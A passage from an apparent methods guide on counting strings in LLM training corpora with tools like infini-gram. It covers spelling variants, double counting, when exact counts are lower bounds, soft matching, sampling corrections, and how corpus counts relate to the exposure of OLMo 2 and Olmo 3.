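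This is the inclusion–exclusion rule, which adds the counts for the two groups and subtracts the count for their overlap. Jia and colleagues used the maximum window of 1,000 tokens. A count became an estimate if any clause had more than 500,000 matches, so the total can combine errors from three estimates.

The forms with a leading space probably add little in the two indexes they used. The Llama 2 tokenizer already puts a space before a query, so a space typed by the user becomes an extra token and the query matches only text with two spaces. The recipe still misses terms that directly follow a bracket or line break. Users can check this for any query by looking at the tokens in the engine's reply.

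The choice of phrase matters as much as its spelling. Jia and colleagues had a language model extract short phrases such as "weakness brushing hair" from the exam questions. A standard medical tool split the same description into "weakness" and "hair", and "hair" occurs near many diagnoses for unrelated reasons. Searching for spelling variants also misses synonyms, such as "high blood pressure" for "hypertension".

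An alternative is to make the text uniform before counting. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six corpora this way. Its program converts all text to lower case and replaces everything except letters with spaces, so one count covers every combination of capitals and punctuation. But the program must process the corpus text itself, which takes far longer than an index lookup. It also removes apostrophes and digits, and without digits it cannot distinguish one year from another.

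### Counting the same text twice

Adding the counts of several strings is safe only if no passage can match more than one of them. "University" and "university" meet this condition, because a word at one position cannot have both spellings. If one string contains another, adding their counts can count the same passage twice.

The exam questions of Jia and colleagues show how large the error can be. Of the 719 questions, 588 end with "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" and 131 with "what is the most likely diagnosis?", so adding the two counts gives the correct total. If a researcher also counts "is the most likely diagnosis?" to catch other phrasings, the sum doubles to 1,438, because all 719 questions contain that string. The shorter string alone is enough if the researcher wants to count every match.

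Strings can also overlap partly. "As an AI language" and "AI language model" both match the phrase "as an AI language model", although neither contains the other. In a byte-level index, even single words cause double counting, since a query for "conscious" also matches "consciousness" and "unconscious". The typed space in the *Counting Clues* recipe causes double counting too, because text with two spaces before a term matches both the form with the typed space and the form without it. It is safest to remove such overlaps from the list before sending any queries.

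### A prompt template from start to finish

Zhong and colleagues tested three language models with a template, a question with two slots that a program fills in for each paper. It starts with "Who are the authors of the paper titled", followed by the title in single quotation marks, and ends with "which was published in" and the year. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often such questions, about any paper, occur in OLMo-mix.

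Searching for complete questions is impractical. Even for one paper, the first word may be capitalized or not, with or without a space before it. The title may be in sentence case or title case, and the quotation marks may be single or double, straight or curly. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 strings. Longer strings also have more places where a copy can differ. Nik Khah found that a 140-word paragraph from a novel typically has a count of zero.

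The researcher therefore cuts the template at its slots, which leaves the opening up to "titled", the phrase "which was published in" and a question mark. Only the opening is distinctive, because "which was published in" is common in ordinary writing about books and any question can end in a question mark. The researcher leaves out the quotation mark after "titled" because its form varies and some tokenizers may combine it with the start of the title. The researcher also leaves out the space after "titled", since it usually belongs to the next token.

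The researcher next decides which variants belong to the pattern. Here they allow a capital or lower-case "who", with or without a space before it, but exclude rewordings such as "entitled" or "called". The two forms without a space must be entered as token numbers. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| First word of the fragment | Space before it | Count | "approx" |
|---|---|---|---|
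| Who | yes | 31 | false |
| Who | no | 12 | false |
| who | yes | 9 | false |
| who | no | 0 | false |
| Sum | | 52 | |

The four token sequences differ only in their first token, so no passage can match two of them, and the sum is exact. But 52 counts only the opening, and some of these questions may not mention a year. Adding "AND which was published in" might exclude those, but that phrase could have more than 50,000 matches, making the result an estimate. The query would also accept passages where the two fragments belong to different sentences.

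With only 52 hits, the researcher can retrieve every passage and read what follows the opening. If 37 continue with a title and a year as in the template, the template occurs exactly 37 times in the chosen spellings. So that others can repeat the search, the researcher has to record the name of the index, the date, the four token sequences with their counts and flags, and the rule for accepting a passage. For a compound query, the researcher also has to record the window and the clause limit, because changing either can change the count.

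## When an exact count is a lower bound

An exact-match count misses other wordings of the same thing, so researchers often treat it as a lower bound. Nik Khah writes that the count "is exact, so it is a floor". That conclusion is sound for the sentences in that study, but an exact count is not always a lower bound, because the matched text can have other meanings. For example, the exact count for "Python" can far exceed the number of mentions of the snake because it includes mentions of the programming language.

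### Four conditions

Suppose a pattern occurs *T* times in a corpus, and a researcher queries *k* strings and gets the counts *c*₁ to *c*ₖ. Then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ ≤ *T*

whenever all of these conditions hold:

- Every queried string belongs to the pattern.
- Every match is a relevant use of the string.
- Every count is exact.
- No occurrence of the pattern contributes more than one match to the sum.

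If the counts are exact, their sum is the number of matches. Each match is a different occurrence of the pattern, so the sum cannot exceed *T*, the total number of occurrences. The difference is the number of occurrences that no query found.

Strictly speaking, relevance includes membership, because a string outside the pattern can only produce irrelevant matches. Treating the two separately still helps, because a researcher can check the list of strings before searching but has to read the matches to check their relevance.

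Each condition is easy to break. If the pattern is "someone who won gold at the Olympic Games", adding "olympics silver medalist" to the list of strings breaks membership and, in FineWeb-Edu, adds 500 hits about other people. The string "olympics gold medalist" belongs to the pattern, but it also matches "Special Olympics gold medalist", which refers to a separate event for people with intellectual disabilities. Subsampled compound counts break exactness, and the estimate for the "this AND that" query was twice the true count. A researcher who adds the counts for "olympic gold medalist" and "gold medalist" counts every hit for the longer phrase twice. A single query can also overcount. If the pattern is a whole row of question marks, a search for ten question marks matches any longer row more than once.

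When a condition fails, the sum can still fall below *T*, because the missed wordings may outnumber the false hits, as they do by a wide margin in the Olympic example. But the researcher can no longer tell from the number which error is larger, so the sum is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Whether the conditions hold also depends on the claim. Nik Khah's sentences are 10 to 16 words long and come from the middle of novels. Two writers are very unlikely to produce such a sentence independently, so nearly every match is a copy, and the count is a lower bound on copies of the sentence. It is not a lower bound on copies of the novel, because an essay that quotes the sentence also adds a match.

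### How far the count can fall short

A lower bound can be correct and almost useless. *SoftMatcha 2* gives the number of hits in FineWeb-Edu for four spellings of the same phrase:

| Phrase | Hits | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 838 | 0.7% |
| olympics gold medallist | 456 | 0.4% |
| olympic gold medalist | 95,816 | 80.1% |
| olympic gold medallist | 22,506 | 18.8% |
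| Sum | 119,616 | 100% |

A researcher who searches only for the first phrase finds 838 of the 119,616 hits for the four spellings, or 0.7 per cent, even though the spellings differ only by an "s" and a doubled "l". The total for all four still excludes the plural "medalists" and sentences such as "she won gold at the Olympics".

A small grammatical error can lower the count as much. "Importance of the machine learning" has 103 hits in the same corpus, while "importance of machine learning" has 12,662. In Chinese, the count also depends on the script. In a sample of 2.24 billion tokens of Chinese web text, a phrase meaning "what I eat at noon" occurs nine times in simplified characters, but the search found no exact match in traditional characters.

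A search engine's matching rules can also make it miss occurrences. *SoftMatcha 2* tested 400 queries on FineWeb-Edu. Its own exact search, which ignores capitals, found nothing for 23 of them, or 5.8 per cent. Infini-gram, which has stricter rules on capitals and spaces, found nothing for 12.3 per cent, so more than half of its zeros came from these rules rather than from the choice of words.

Names can also be written in several ways. Zhong and colleagues searched for each paper's title with the first author's full name nearby, as in "Attention is all you need AND Ashish Vaswani". Even among the 134 most cited papers, the median count in OLMo 2's training data was 4.5, and at least a quarter had a count of zero. Some of these papers may be missing from the corpus, but the queries also miss citations in the many reference lists that print only initials, because "Ashish Vaswani" does not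 match "A. Vaswani".

This looseness is a particular problem when comparing counts. Suppose someone wants to know whether FineWeb-Edu mentions Olympic gold medalists more often than silver medalists. Searching for "olympic gold medalist" and "olympics silver medalist" gives 95,816 and 500 matches, a ratio of 192 to 1. With "olympics" in both phrases, the counts are 838 and 500, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Two lower bounds do not show which true number is larger. A comparison requires at least using the same form in both queries, and also some reason to think that they catch about the same share of the mentions they are meant to count.

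### Longer passages and lost copies

For a passage from a book, the researcher also has to choose how much of it to search for. Adding a word can never raise the count, because every occurrence of the longer string contains the shorter one. It can lower the count by excluding matches unrelated to the book, which is welcome, or by excluding copies of the passage that differ at that point.

Nik Khah tested this with twelve passages from the middle of six novels, starting with six words of each passage, adding one word at a time up to 40, and counting every version in OLMo-mix. Most passages kept the same count up to 40 words, which Nik Khah takes as a sign that the matches come from copies of the whole book. A minority lost 90 per cent or more of their count past 25 words, where the copies begin to differ in formatting. One fell to zero by the tenth word, although all six novels are in the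 corpus.

The counts in these curves stay level and then drop sharply in one place, so adding a single word to the search text can exclude most of the copies. This pattern suggests that many copies differ from the search text at the same point, as they would if many websites had taken the text from the same edition and inherited its line breaks and quotation marks. If each word instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of differing in a given copy, the counts would decline gradually, with 67 per cent of the copies still matching at 40 words and 24 per cent at 140.

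Short strings have the opposite problem, because they often match by coincidence. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measures how much of a song or book occurs word for word in a large corpus. Starting at each word of the work, its program searches the corpus for a five-word string and extends the string as long as the corpus still contains it. The result is the share of the work's words that lie inside a match of some minimum length. The program ignores matches of fewer than five words to reduce coincidental matches, but some five-word phrases, such as "at the end of the", also occur in almost any book.

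A researcher can choose a length by repeating Nik Khah's test on the passage. The count usually falls steeply over the first few words, as chance matches disappear, and then levels off. Any length in the level range is long enough to be specific to the passage and short enough to match most copies. If the count never levels off, the researcher can search for several separate pieces of the passage and take the largest count among the pieces clearly specific to it. Adding the counts would overcount, because a complete copy contains all the pieces.

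Some copies differ in wording. Nik Khah changed one or two words in each of twelve famous lines to create sentences that nobody had written, but people had already used two of them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) searched the Pile for near-copies of passages that it contains more than once. Almost 30 per cent of these passages had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced. For 10 per cent, there were as many near-copies as exact copies, so the exact count was half of the total.

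*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) measures exact copies and near-copies separately. It counts exact duplicates of every 32-token stretch in a passage. To find near-copies, it uses a neural network to pick out passages with a similar meaning, then keeps those with a small edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Because it compares characters, it also finds copies that a tokenizer has split differently. Many of the near-copies are slight variations on boilerplate.

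### Renamed variables in code

The same problem is worse in program code. Programmers who copy a function often rename its variables to suit their own program, and each new name breaks an exact match even though the code still does the same thing.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured the effect on OlmoTrace, which looks for the longest word-for-word matches between a text and a corpus. They took fragments from a set of 100,000 pieces of public code and used a program to alter the names in them. Each word of more than three characters that appeared more than twice in a fragment had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced throughout by a random string of four letters and four digits.

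OlmoTrace then had to find the piece of code each fragment came from. The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A search scores 1 if the true source is ranked first, ½ if it is second and ⅓ if it is third, and the mean over all searches is given as a percentage. For comparison, Gurioli and colleagues tested their own hybrid method, which uses a neural network to shortlist 100 similar pieces and then ranks them by how many short sequences of characters they share with the fragment.

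| Length of fragment (tokens) | Names per fragment, on average | OlmoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 4 | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 9 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 16 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 | 87 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Exact matching does better on fragments of seven tokens, because fragments that short seldom contain a renamed variable. By 60 tokens, the hybrid method scores twice as high. The comparison slightly favors the hybrid method because its figures come from a test that altered only half of the fragments, but in a separate test, more frequent renaming lowered its score by only a few points. Gurioli and colleagues explain that the new names break a long fragment into short exact pieces. Many other programs contain the same pieces, so they no longer distinguish the true source.

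These scores measure ranking, and renaming affects a count more. OlmoTrace can still use the pieces between the new names, but a count of the whole fragment misses the copy if even one name changes. The random names are less natural than those a programmer would choose, but an exact search fails on any new name.

Researchers who study copied code sort it into four types, each of which can serve as a definition of the pattern to count. Type 1 covers copies that differ only in spacing, comments and layout. Type 2 also allows different names and values, type 3 also allows added or deleted statements, and type 4 covers code that is written differently but does the same thing. An exact-match count is a lower bound for all four types, and it can miss even type 1 copies because one extra space can make two copies different strings. Someone looking for copies of a program may do better to search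 for a distinctive error message, which people have less reason to change than the variable names around it.

### Finding other wordings by soft matching

A researcher can list spelling variants by hand but will not think of every wording. Soft matching searches for similar phrases automatically. *SoftMatcha 2* uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from the contexts in which words appear, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. It measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical words and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

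To compare two phrases of equal length, the program combines the similarities *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on of the words in each position:

similarity = 1 − log_β [ (β^(1−*c*₁) − 1) + (β^(1−*c*₂) − 1) + … + 1 ], with β = 10,000.

For example, the similarity between "gold" and "bronze" is 0.63, and between "medal" and "medals" it is 0.85. The formula gives 0.62 for "gold medal" and "bronze medals". The result is always at or slightly below the lowest similarity of any word pair, so one poor match lowers the score of the whole phrase. If one phrase has an extra word, the program multiplies the score by a factor below 1. The penalty is small for words that carry little information, like "the" and "of", and larger for rarer words.

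The number of similar phrases grows quickly with length, because each word has several possible substitutes. The program keeps the search manageable by building the phrases one word at a time and checking them against the corpus as it goes. For the query "olympics gold medal", it works as follows:

1. It lists everything similar enough to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", and looks up each item in the corpus. It drops those that do not occur.
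2. It extends each remaining item with possible substitutes for "gold", keeps the phrases that are similar enough to "olympics gold", and again drops those that do not occur.
3. It does the same for "medal". The phrases that remain are the results.

The search can drop a phrase as soon as its opening words are not found in the corpus without losing any matches, because the full phrase cannot occur there either. This saves a lot of work. In a test on 8.6 billion tokens with a similarity threshold of 0.5, the first five tokens of a query typically had about 75,000 similar phrases, of which only about 49 occurred in the corpus.

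The threshold sets how similar a phrase must be. The program starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it until it has found 20 phrases or reaches a floor of 0.45. The developers chose this floor because lower values bring in unrelated phrases. "Natural language software" scores 0.446 against "natural language processing", so it falls just below the floor.

No similarity threshold can separate the right phrases from the wrong ones, because words with different or even opposite meanings appear in similar contexts. For the query "olympics gold medalist", "olympics silver medalist" scores 84.8 per cent and "olympic gold medallist" only 82.0 per cent. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the phrases in the published results total 97,110 hits, which leaves out all 22,506 hits for the common British spelling. Lowering the threshold to 82 per cent raises the total to 120,116, including 500 hits for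 "olympics silver medalist".

In that example, the silver medalists add only 0.4 per cent to the total, but wrong matches can also have a completely different meaning from the query. A German query for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books", with a score of 53.8 per cent. The Russian for "I really love coffee" returned the same sentence about tea, at 77.8 per cent. The developers read 36 matches between benchmark questions and the corpus that only the soft search had found, and seven were false.

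Soft matching also misses some wordings. It compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." to "United States", and the published searches list only the 20 best phrases. A total of soft matches is therefore an estimate that can be too high or too low.

It is more useful as a source of candidates for exact counting. A researcher can go through the list, cross out the phrases that don't belong to the pattern and add up the exact counts of the rest. In the Olympic list, crossing out "olympics silver medalist" and the other wrong phrases leaves the four spellings, whose counts add up to 119,616. Reading 20 phrases takes a minute and is enough to decide which ones belong, but it doesn't show whether each hit is relevant, because the list gives no context.

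### Matches that do not belong

Some irrelevant matches come from words with several meanings. A soft search for the Italian phrase "generalmente di proprietà di" ("generally owned by") returned four hits for "generalmente proprietà", where "proprietà" means "characteristic". An exact query for "proprietà" would also match both senses.

Titles can also be ordinary phrases. Zhong and colleagues counted Google results for each paper's title and authors. Their search for "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, a paper nobody had cited, returned 49.3 million results. A short title causes the same problem in any search, although Google's totals are not exact counts of a fixed corpus. To limit these errors, they removed every paper above the 80th percentile of results in its citation group. This removes the most extreme errors, but it also discards papers that really are popular and leaves the smaller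 errors in place.

Whether to count quotations depends on the claim the count is meant to support. In pretraining text, "I am an AI" may be a chatbot's output, a robot's line in a novel or a journalist's report of what a chatbot wrote. All three are relevant to how often a model could have encountered the words, but only the first is relevant to how much chatbot output the corpus contains.

Šekrst shows that a string search can go badly wrong when matches are rare. A search of 42,500 texts generated by a small Pythia model found 62 passages in which the model seemed to describe itself as an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and found that the model wasn't describing itself in any of them. That search covered a model's output, but a corpus search can fail in the same way. When there are so few hits, the best check is to read them all. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion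 tokens in Dolma 1.7, or about 730 times in total, and one person could read those hits in a day or two.

Compound queries can count passages that mention two things without connecting them. When Jia and colleagues counted diagnoses near symptoms, they excluded symptoms that the exam question said the patient did not have, which affected 16 of the 719 questions. But a passage in the corpus still counts if it says that the disease does not cause the symptom, or if it lists twenty diseases in a row. Jia and colleagues only needed to rank five diagnoses, and errors that affect all five alike do little harm to a ranking. However, the counts would not be a lower bound on the number of passages saying that the disease causes the symptom.

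Boilerplate is text that many pages repeat, such as licence terms, cookie notices and website footers. Its matches are real occurrences of the string, so they belong in a count of how often the words occur, but not in a count of how many people hold an opinion or use an expression. If a news site prints a slogan at the bottom of 9,000 articles, all 9,000 occurrences have the same author.

### Correcting the count with a sample

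When a search returns thousands of hits, too many to read, a researcher can correct the bound by reading a random sample. If *r* of the *n* sampled hits are relevant, the researcher works out the lowest share of relevant hits that is reasonably compatible with this result, then multiplies the full count by that share to get a new lower bound.

Suppose a phrase has 12,000 hits. A researcher numbers them from 1 to 12,000, draws 100 different numbers at random and opens the document at each of those ranks. Infini-gram shows up to 1,000 tokens of a document by default and up to 10,000 on request, which is usually enough context to judge a hit. Suppose 83 of the 100 hits are relevant.

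The simplest estimate is 0.83 × 12,000 = 9,960 relevant hits. This is not a safe lower bound, because the sample may by luck contain more relevant hits than average. The lower confidence limit allows for such luck. It is the share *p* at which a sample of 100 would contain 83 or more relevant hits only 5 per cent of the time:

Σ (from *j* = 83 to 100) C(100, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where C(100, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* hits out of 100. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.756, so the corrected bound is

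0.756 × 12,000 ≈ 9,070.

This method sets the bound too high in at most 5 per cent of cases. Many statistical calculators instead report a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which allows for errors in both directions. Its lower end here is 0.742, which gives a more cautious bound of about 8,900. The common shortcut based on the normal distribution, 0.83 − 1.645 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100), gives 0.768 and a bound of about 9,220, which is slightly too high.

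The bound depends on both the share of relevant hits and the size of the sample:

| Hits read | Relevant | Lower limit of the share | Bound for 12,000 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 0.756 | 9,070 |
| 400 | 332 | 0.796 | 9,550 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.970 | 11,640 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.020 | 240 |

Reading four times as many hits raises the bound by only about 5 per cent, so 100 is often enough. Even if every sampled hit is relevant, the bound stays below the full count of 12,000, because a few per cent of the unread hits could still be irrelevant. If only 5 of 100 hits are relevant, the bound drops to 240, less than half of the simple estimate of 600. In that case, searching for a more specific phrase makes more sense than reading more hits.

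The sample has to be random, because the first 100 hits might all come from copies of one licence agreement. The researcher should also write down what counts as relevant before reading the sample and treat doubtful hits as irrelevant, since wrongly excluding a hit only lowers the bound.

The correction fixes only the relevance condition. It cannot make an estimated compound count reliable, because the 12,000 would be uncertain too. Several strings can share one sample if their hits do not overlap. The researcher numbers all the hits together and samples from the whole list, so common strings get more of the sample. In the Olympic example, a sample of 100 from the 119,616 hits would contain fewer than one hit for "olympics gold medalist" on average. The sample would provide almost no information about how many of that string's 838 hits refer to the Special Olympics, but even if all of them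 did, the total would change by only 0.7 per cent.

The lower bound needs no correction for wordings the researcher never queried, because they can only add to the true count. If the 12,000 hits came from one of a phrase's four spellings, 9,070 is still a valid lower bound for the pattern, though perhaps a very loose one.

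## From the searched corpus to a model's training data

Reading a sample of hits can justify a lower bound, but the bound applies only to the corpus that was searched. Suppose the 12,000 hits in the last example came from OLMo-mix, so that OLMo-mix contains at least 9,070 relevant occurrences of the phrase. A researcher can conclude that OLMo 2 processed the phrase at least 9,070 times only if training used every one of those occurrences.

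### When a count bounds exposure

Let a string have *c* copies in the indexed corpus. If the model processed copy *i* a total of *p*ᵢ times, and processed the string *u* times in text outside the index, its exposure is

*E* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_c + *u*.

If training used every copy at least once, each *p* is at least 1, so *E* ≥ *c*. Further passes and further data only raise *E*, so the lower bound still holds, though it can be loose. For the same reason, the count can't be read as an upper bound.

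The lower bound can fail when some copies never reached the model. Developers often filter a source before training on it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took OLMo 2's code from StarCoder, a collection of public programs, and dropped every repository with fewer than two stars on GitHub. A function with 40 copies in StarCoder might occur only in repositories that Ai2 dropped. Removing duplicates has a similar effect. Pythia has standard models and models trained on a deduplicated Pile, and a count from the full Pile can be too high for the deduplicated ones. Nik Khah used the standard models for this reason.

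A researcher can also search the wrong version of a corpus. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for training texts behind the confidence that models express in their answers, and for OLMo 2 it searches Dolma 1.7. OLMo 2's academic papers, mathematical text and encyclopedias came from Dolma 1.7, but these make up 107 billion of the model's 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens, less than 3 per cent. Nearly all the rest is web text from DCLM-baseline, a different selection of pages. Many pages are probably in both corpora, but a hit in Dolma 1.7 does not guarantee that OLMo 2 was trained on the page.

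The training program itself causes smaller losses. OLMo-core, the program used to train Olmo 3, cuts each file of tokens into non-overlapping windows of fixed length and drops the leftover tokens at the end, according to the documentation of MaxText, a library for training language models. Olmo 3's windows are 8,192 tokens long, so a cut falls inside a string of *n* tokens with a probability of about (*n* − 1) ÷ 8,192. That is 0.2 per cent for a sentence of 15 tokens and 12 per cent for a passage of 1,000. When a cut splits a string, the model processes the two parts separately.

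Ai2 removed documents in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times in a row. If any such runs remain, OLMo 2's training program ignores them when it computes the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. The index could therefore contain a long row of question marks without the model learning to predict it.

### How often OLMo 2 processed its corpus

OLMo 2 is a useful test case because Ai2 published the data for every stage of its training. Among the open models that Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) considered in *OLMo-Detect*, only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 meet that standard.

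OLMo-mix has 3.90 trillion tokens by OLMo 2's own tokenizer. Dividing each model's pretraining tokens by this total gives the number of passes:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Passes over OLMo-mix | Mid-training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 1.03 | one of 50 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90 trillion | 1.00 | three of 50 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 1.28 | three of 100 billion, one of 300 billion |
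| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | 1.55 | three of 100 billion, one of 300 billion |

Dividing the 7B model's training token count by infini-gram's total of 4.58 trillion, which is counted in Llama 2 tokens, would wrongly suggest that the model skipped 15 per cent of the corpus.

All four models made at least one pass through OLMo-mix, to within rounding, so a count in the mix is a lower bound on how often they processed the text in training, apart from the small losses in the training program. If training finished the whole mix before starting again, the 13B model processed 28 per cent of the mix twice, and the 32B model 55 per cent.

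Mid-training adds more repeats, but not evenly. Ai2 drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from a second collection, Dolmino Mix. Walsh and colleagues list how much of each source went into each sample, where 400 per cent means four passes:

| Source | 50 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion | Also in OLMo-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 3.2% | 6.9% | 20.8% | yes |
| Academic papers | 5.2% | 16.7% | 100% | yes |
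| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 100% | 100% | 400% | yes |
| FLAN (instructions with answers) | 50% | 100% | 200% | no |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 100% | 200% | 400% | no |
| Mathematics, mostly synthetic | 100% | 200% | 400% | no |

If a sentence occurs once in OLMo-mix, in a Wikipedia article, the 13B model processed it once or twice in pretraining. Ai2 then ran mid-training four times from the same starting point. The three shorter runs each processed the sentence once more and the longest run processed it four more times, so three of the resulting models had two or three exposures and the fourth had five or six. Ai2 averaged the four models' weights to make the final model, so no single number describes its exposure. The total across pretraining and all four mid-training runs is eight or nine, compared with a corpus count of 1.

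A sentence from an ordinary web page may have been used only in pretraining, because the filtered web pages are only part of the original web text and even the longest run used only a fifth of them. Two strings with equal counts can therefore differ several-fold in exposure if one comes mainly from encyclopedias and the other from the web. Looking up the source of each hit helps detect such differences.

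### What the instruct-model indexes add

The OLMo-mix index covers only pretraining data. The public infini-gram service also has indexes for three finished assistants: OLMo 2 13B Instruct, OLMo 2 32B Instruct and a version of OLMoE, a related Ai2 model. The 32B index has 35.2 billion (0.8 per cent) more tokens than the OLMo-mix index.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that about 34 billion of these tokens come from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training. They left out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data. The remaining sources are FLAN, Stack Exchange and the mathematics collection. Together they contain 81 million documents, which matches the number the index adds for mid-training. The index therefore counts the new sources, but it does not count a Wikipedia article again when mid-training repeats it. The omitted sources make up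 60 per cent of the 50-billion-token sample and 76 per cent of the largest one.

A researcher can still use the instruct index to separate the later data from pretraining. The index contains all of OLMo-mix, so subtracting a phrase's OLMo-mix count from its count in the index gives the number of occurrences in the added text, as with RedPajama and C4. In an invented example, a phrase with 730 hits in OLMo-mix and 1,130 in the instruct index has 400 in the added text, which makes up less than 1 per cent of the indexed text.

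The choice of instruct index matters for such phrases. Before post-training the 32B model, Ai2 removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, because it had linked them to answers beginning "As an AI language model". The 13B model's data still contained those instructions. The 7B model has no index of its own. It shares its example dialogues with the 13B model, but Ai2 built each model's preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones, separately.

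Text in post-training data can also affect the model differently from text on a web page. In preference training, the model processes both answers in a pair, but the training makes the worse answer less likely relative to the better one, so an occurrence in a rejected answer can have the opposite effect to one on a web page. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. No index of the published data contains these answers, because they are generated during training.

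Shi and colleagues needed text that OLMo 2 had not trained on, so they built their own infini-gram index of the full training data for each model size. They kept a candidate text only if fewer than 20 per cent of its 13-token sequences occurred in the index. Repeated passes over the data do not affect this check, but leaving a whole training stage out of the index would.

### Olmo 3: a pool and a mix

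Ai2 published the data for Olmo 3 too, but anyone who wants to count strings in it has to choose the right release. Ai2's *olmo 3 pre training*, a list of its data releases, keeps the pools of text that Ai2 considered separate from the mixes it used. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the sizes for pretraining:

| Source | Pool, billion tokens | Mix, billion tokens | Mix ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
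| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 2.99 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 | 152 | 4.46 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

A count in the pool is neither a lower nor an upper bound on exposure. The mix leaves out some of the pool's text, including a third of the encyclopedia text, and it contains many documents several times.

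The ratios also hide large differences within each source. Ai2 first removed duplicates from its web data, reducing it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It then sorted the pages by topic and quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. A page with 500 identical copies in Common Crawl would have one copy in the pool and between zero and seven in the mix. The number of copies on the web is therefore almost no guide to how often the model was trained on the page.

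The released mixes are reconstructions that contain all the tokens used in training. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B on one full pass over the 5.93 trillion tokens of the pretraining mix, so a count in that mix is a lower bound on how often the text occurs in the 7B model's training data. Ai2 stopped pretraining the 32B model after 5.5 trillion tokens, or 93 per cent of the mix. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists a separate mix of that size for the 32B model, and that mix is the better one to search for this model.

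Neither mix has a public infini-gram index. The Common Crawl snapshots in the infini-gram mini service are no substitute, because they date from 2025 and Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024. When the programmer Simon Willison tried OlmoTrace on an Olmo 3 answer about himself in November 2025, it found matching phrases in documents unrelated to him.

Magnusson and colleagues' counts stop at six tokens, so researchers would have to index the mix themselves to count longer strings. If the Llama 2 tokenizer again produces 17 per cent more tokens than Ai2's, an ordinary infini-gram index of the larger mix would take up about 49 terabytes.

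### Models that processed part of a corpus

Researchers often study a model partway through training. Ai2 released thousands of intermediate versions of OLMo 2. The 7B model had processed a fifth of OLMo-mix after 780 billion tokens. At that point, a text's count in the full corpus is not a lower bound on how often the model has seen it, but it can still give an estimate.

Suppose the model has processed a random fraction *f* of the corpus, in a single partial pass. Each copy of a string then has a probability *f* of being in the processed part. Adding up this probability over *c* copies gives the expected number of exposures, *f* · *c*. The chance that the model missed any one copy is 1 − *f*. If the copies are independent of each other, the chance that it missed all of them is (1 − *f*)ᶜ, so

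*P*(at least one exposure) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᶜ.

With *f* = 0.2 and *c* = 5, the expected number of exposures is 0.2 × 5 = 1, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, so the model has never processed about a third of the strings with five copies. A string needs 14 copies before the chance of at least one exposure passes 95 per cent.

The gap matters less when *f* is close to 1. Olmo 3 32B processed about 93 per cent of the larger mix, so a string with one copy there has about a 7 per cent chance of having been missed, and a string with two copies about 0.5 per cent.

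Copies are often not independent. If all five are on one short page, the model processed either all of them or none. The expected number of exposures is still 1, but the chance of at least one falls from 67 to 20 per cent. If the copies are on two such pages, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent. The exponent should therefore be the number of separate groups of copies. The number of documents that contain the string is a reasonable substitute. It is cautious for long documents, because the training program may cut them into windows and use these at different times.

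Even documents can cluster, for example if the model trains on one source before another. The researcher can then infer little about any particular string from the fraction *f* and needs the actual order of the data, which is available for Pythia.

### Proxy corpora for closed models

When a model's training data is secret, researchers sometimes search an open corpus instead, but the resulting count is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the model's exposure to the string. In the formula for exposure, every *p* could be zero, because the developers may have filtered out all the pages with the string. The term *u* could be any size, because they may have used books, licensed archives or web pages that the open corpus lacks.

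Text frequencies can differ substantially between two corpora even when both come from Common Crawl. Infini-gram mini finds "University of Washington" 98 times per gigabyte in the January 2025 crawl and 192 times per gigabyte in DCLM-baseline, a corpus filtered from earlier crawls. The frequencies of rarer text differ by much more than a factor of two.

In Nik Khah's data, the Pile was a poor proxy for OLMo-mix. Its counts predicted which sentences were common in OLMo-mix little better than chance. For 747 sentences from the middle of six novels, the rank correlation between the counts in the two corpora was 0.15. A rank correlation of 1 means that both corpora put the sentences in the same order of frequency, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

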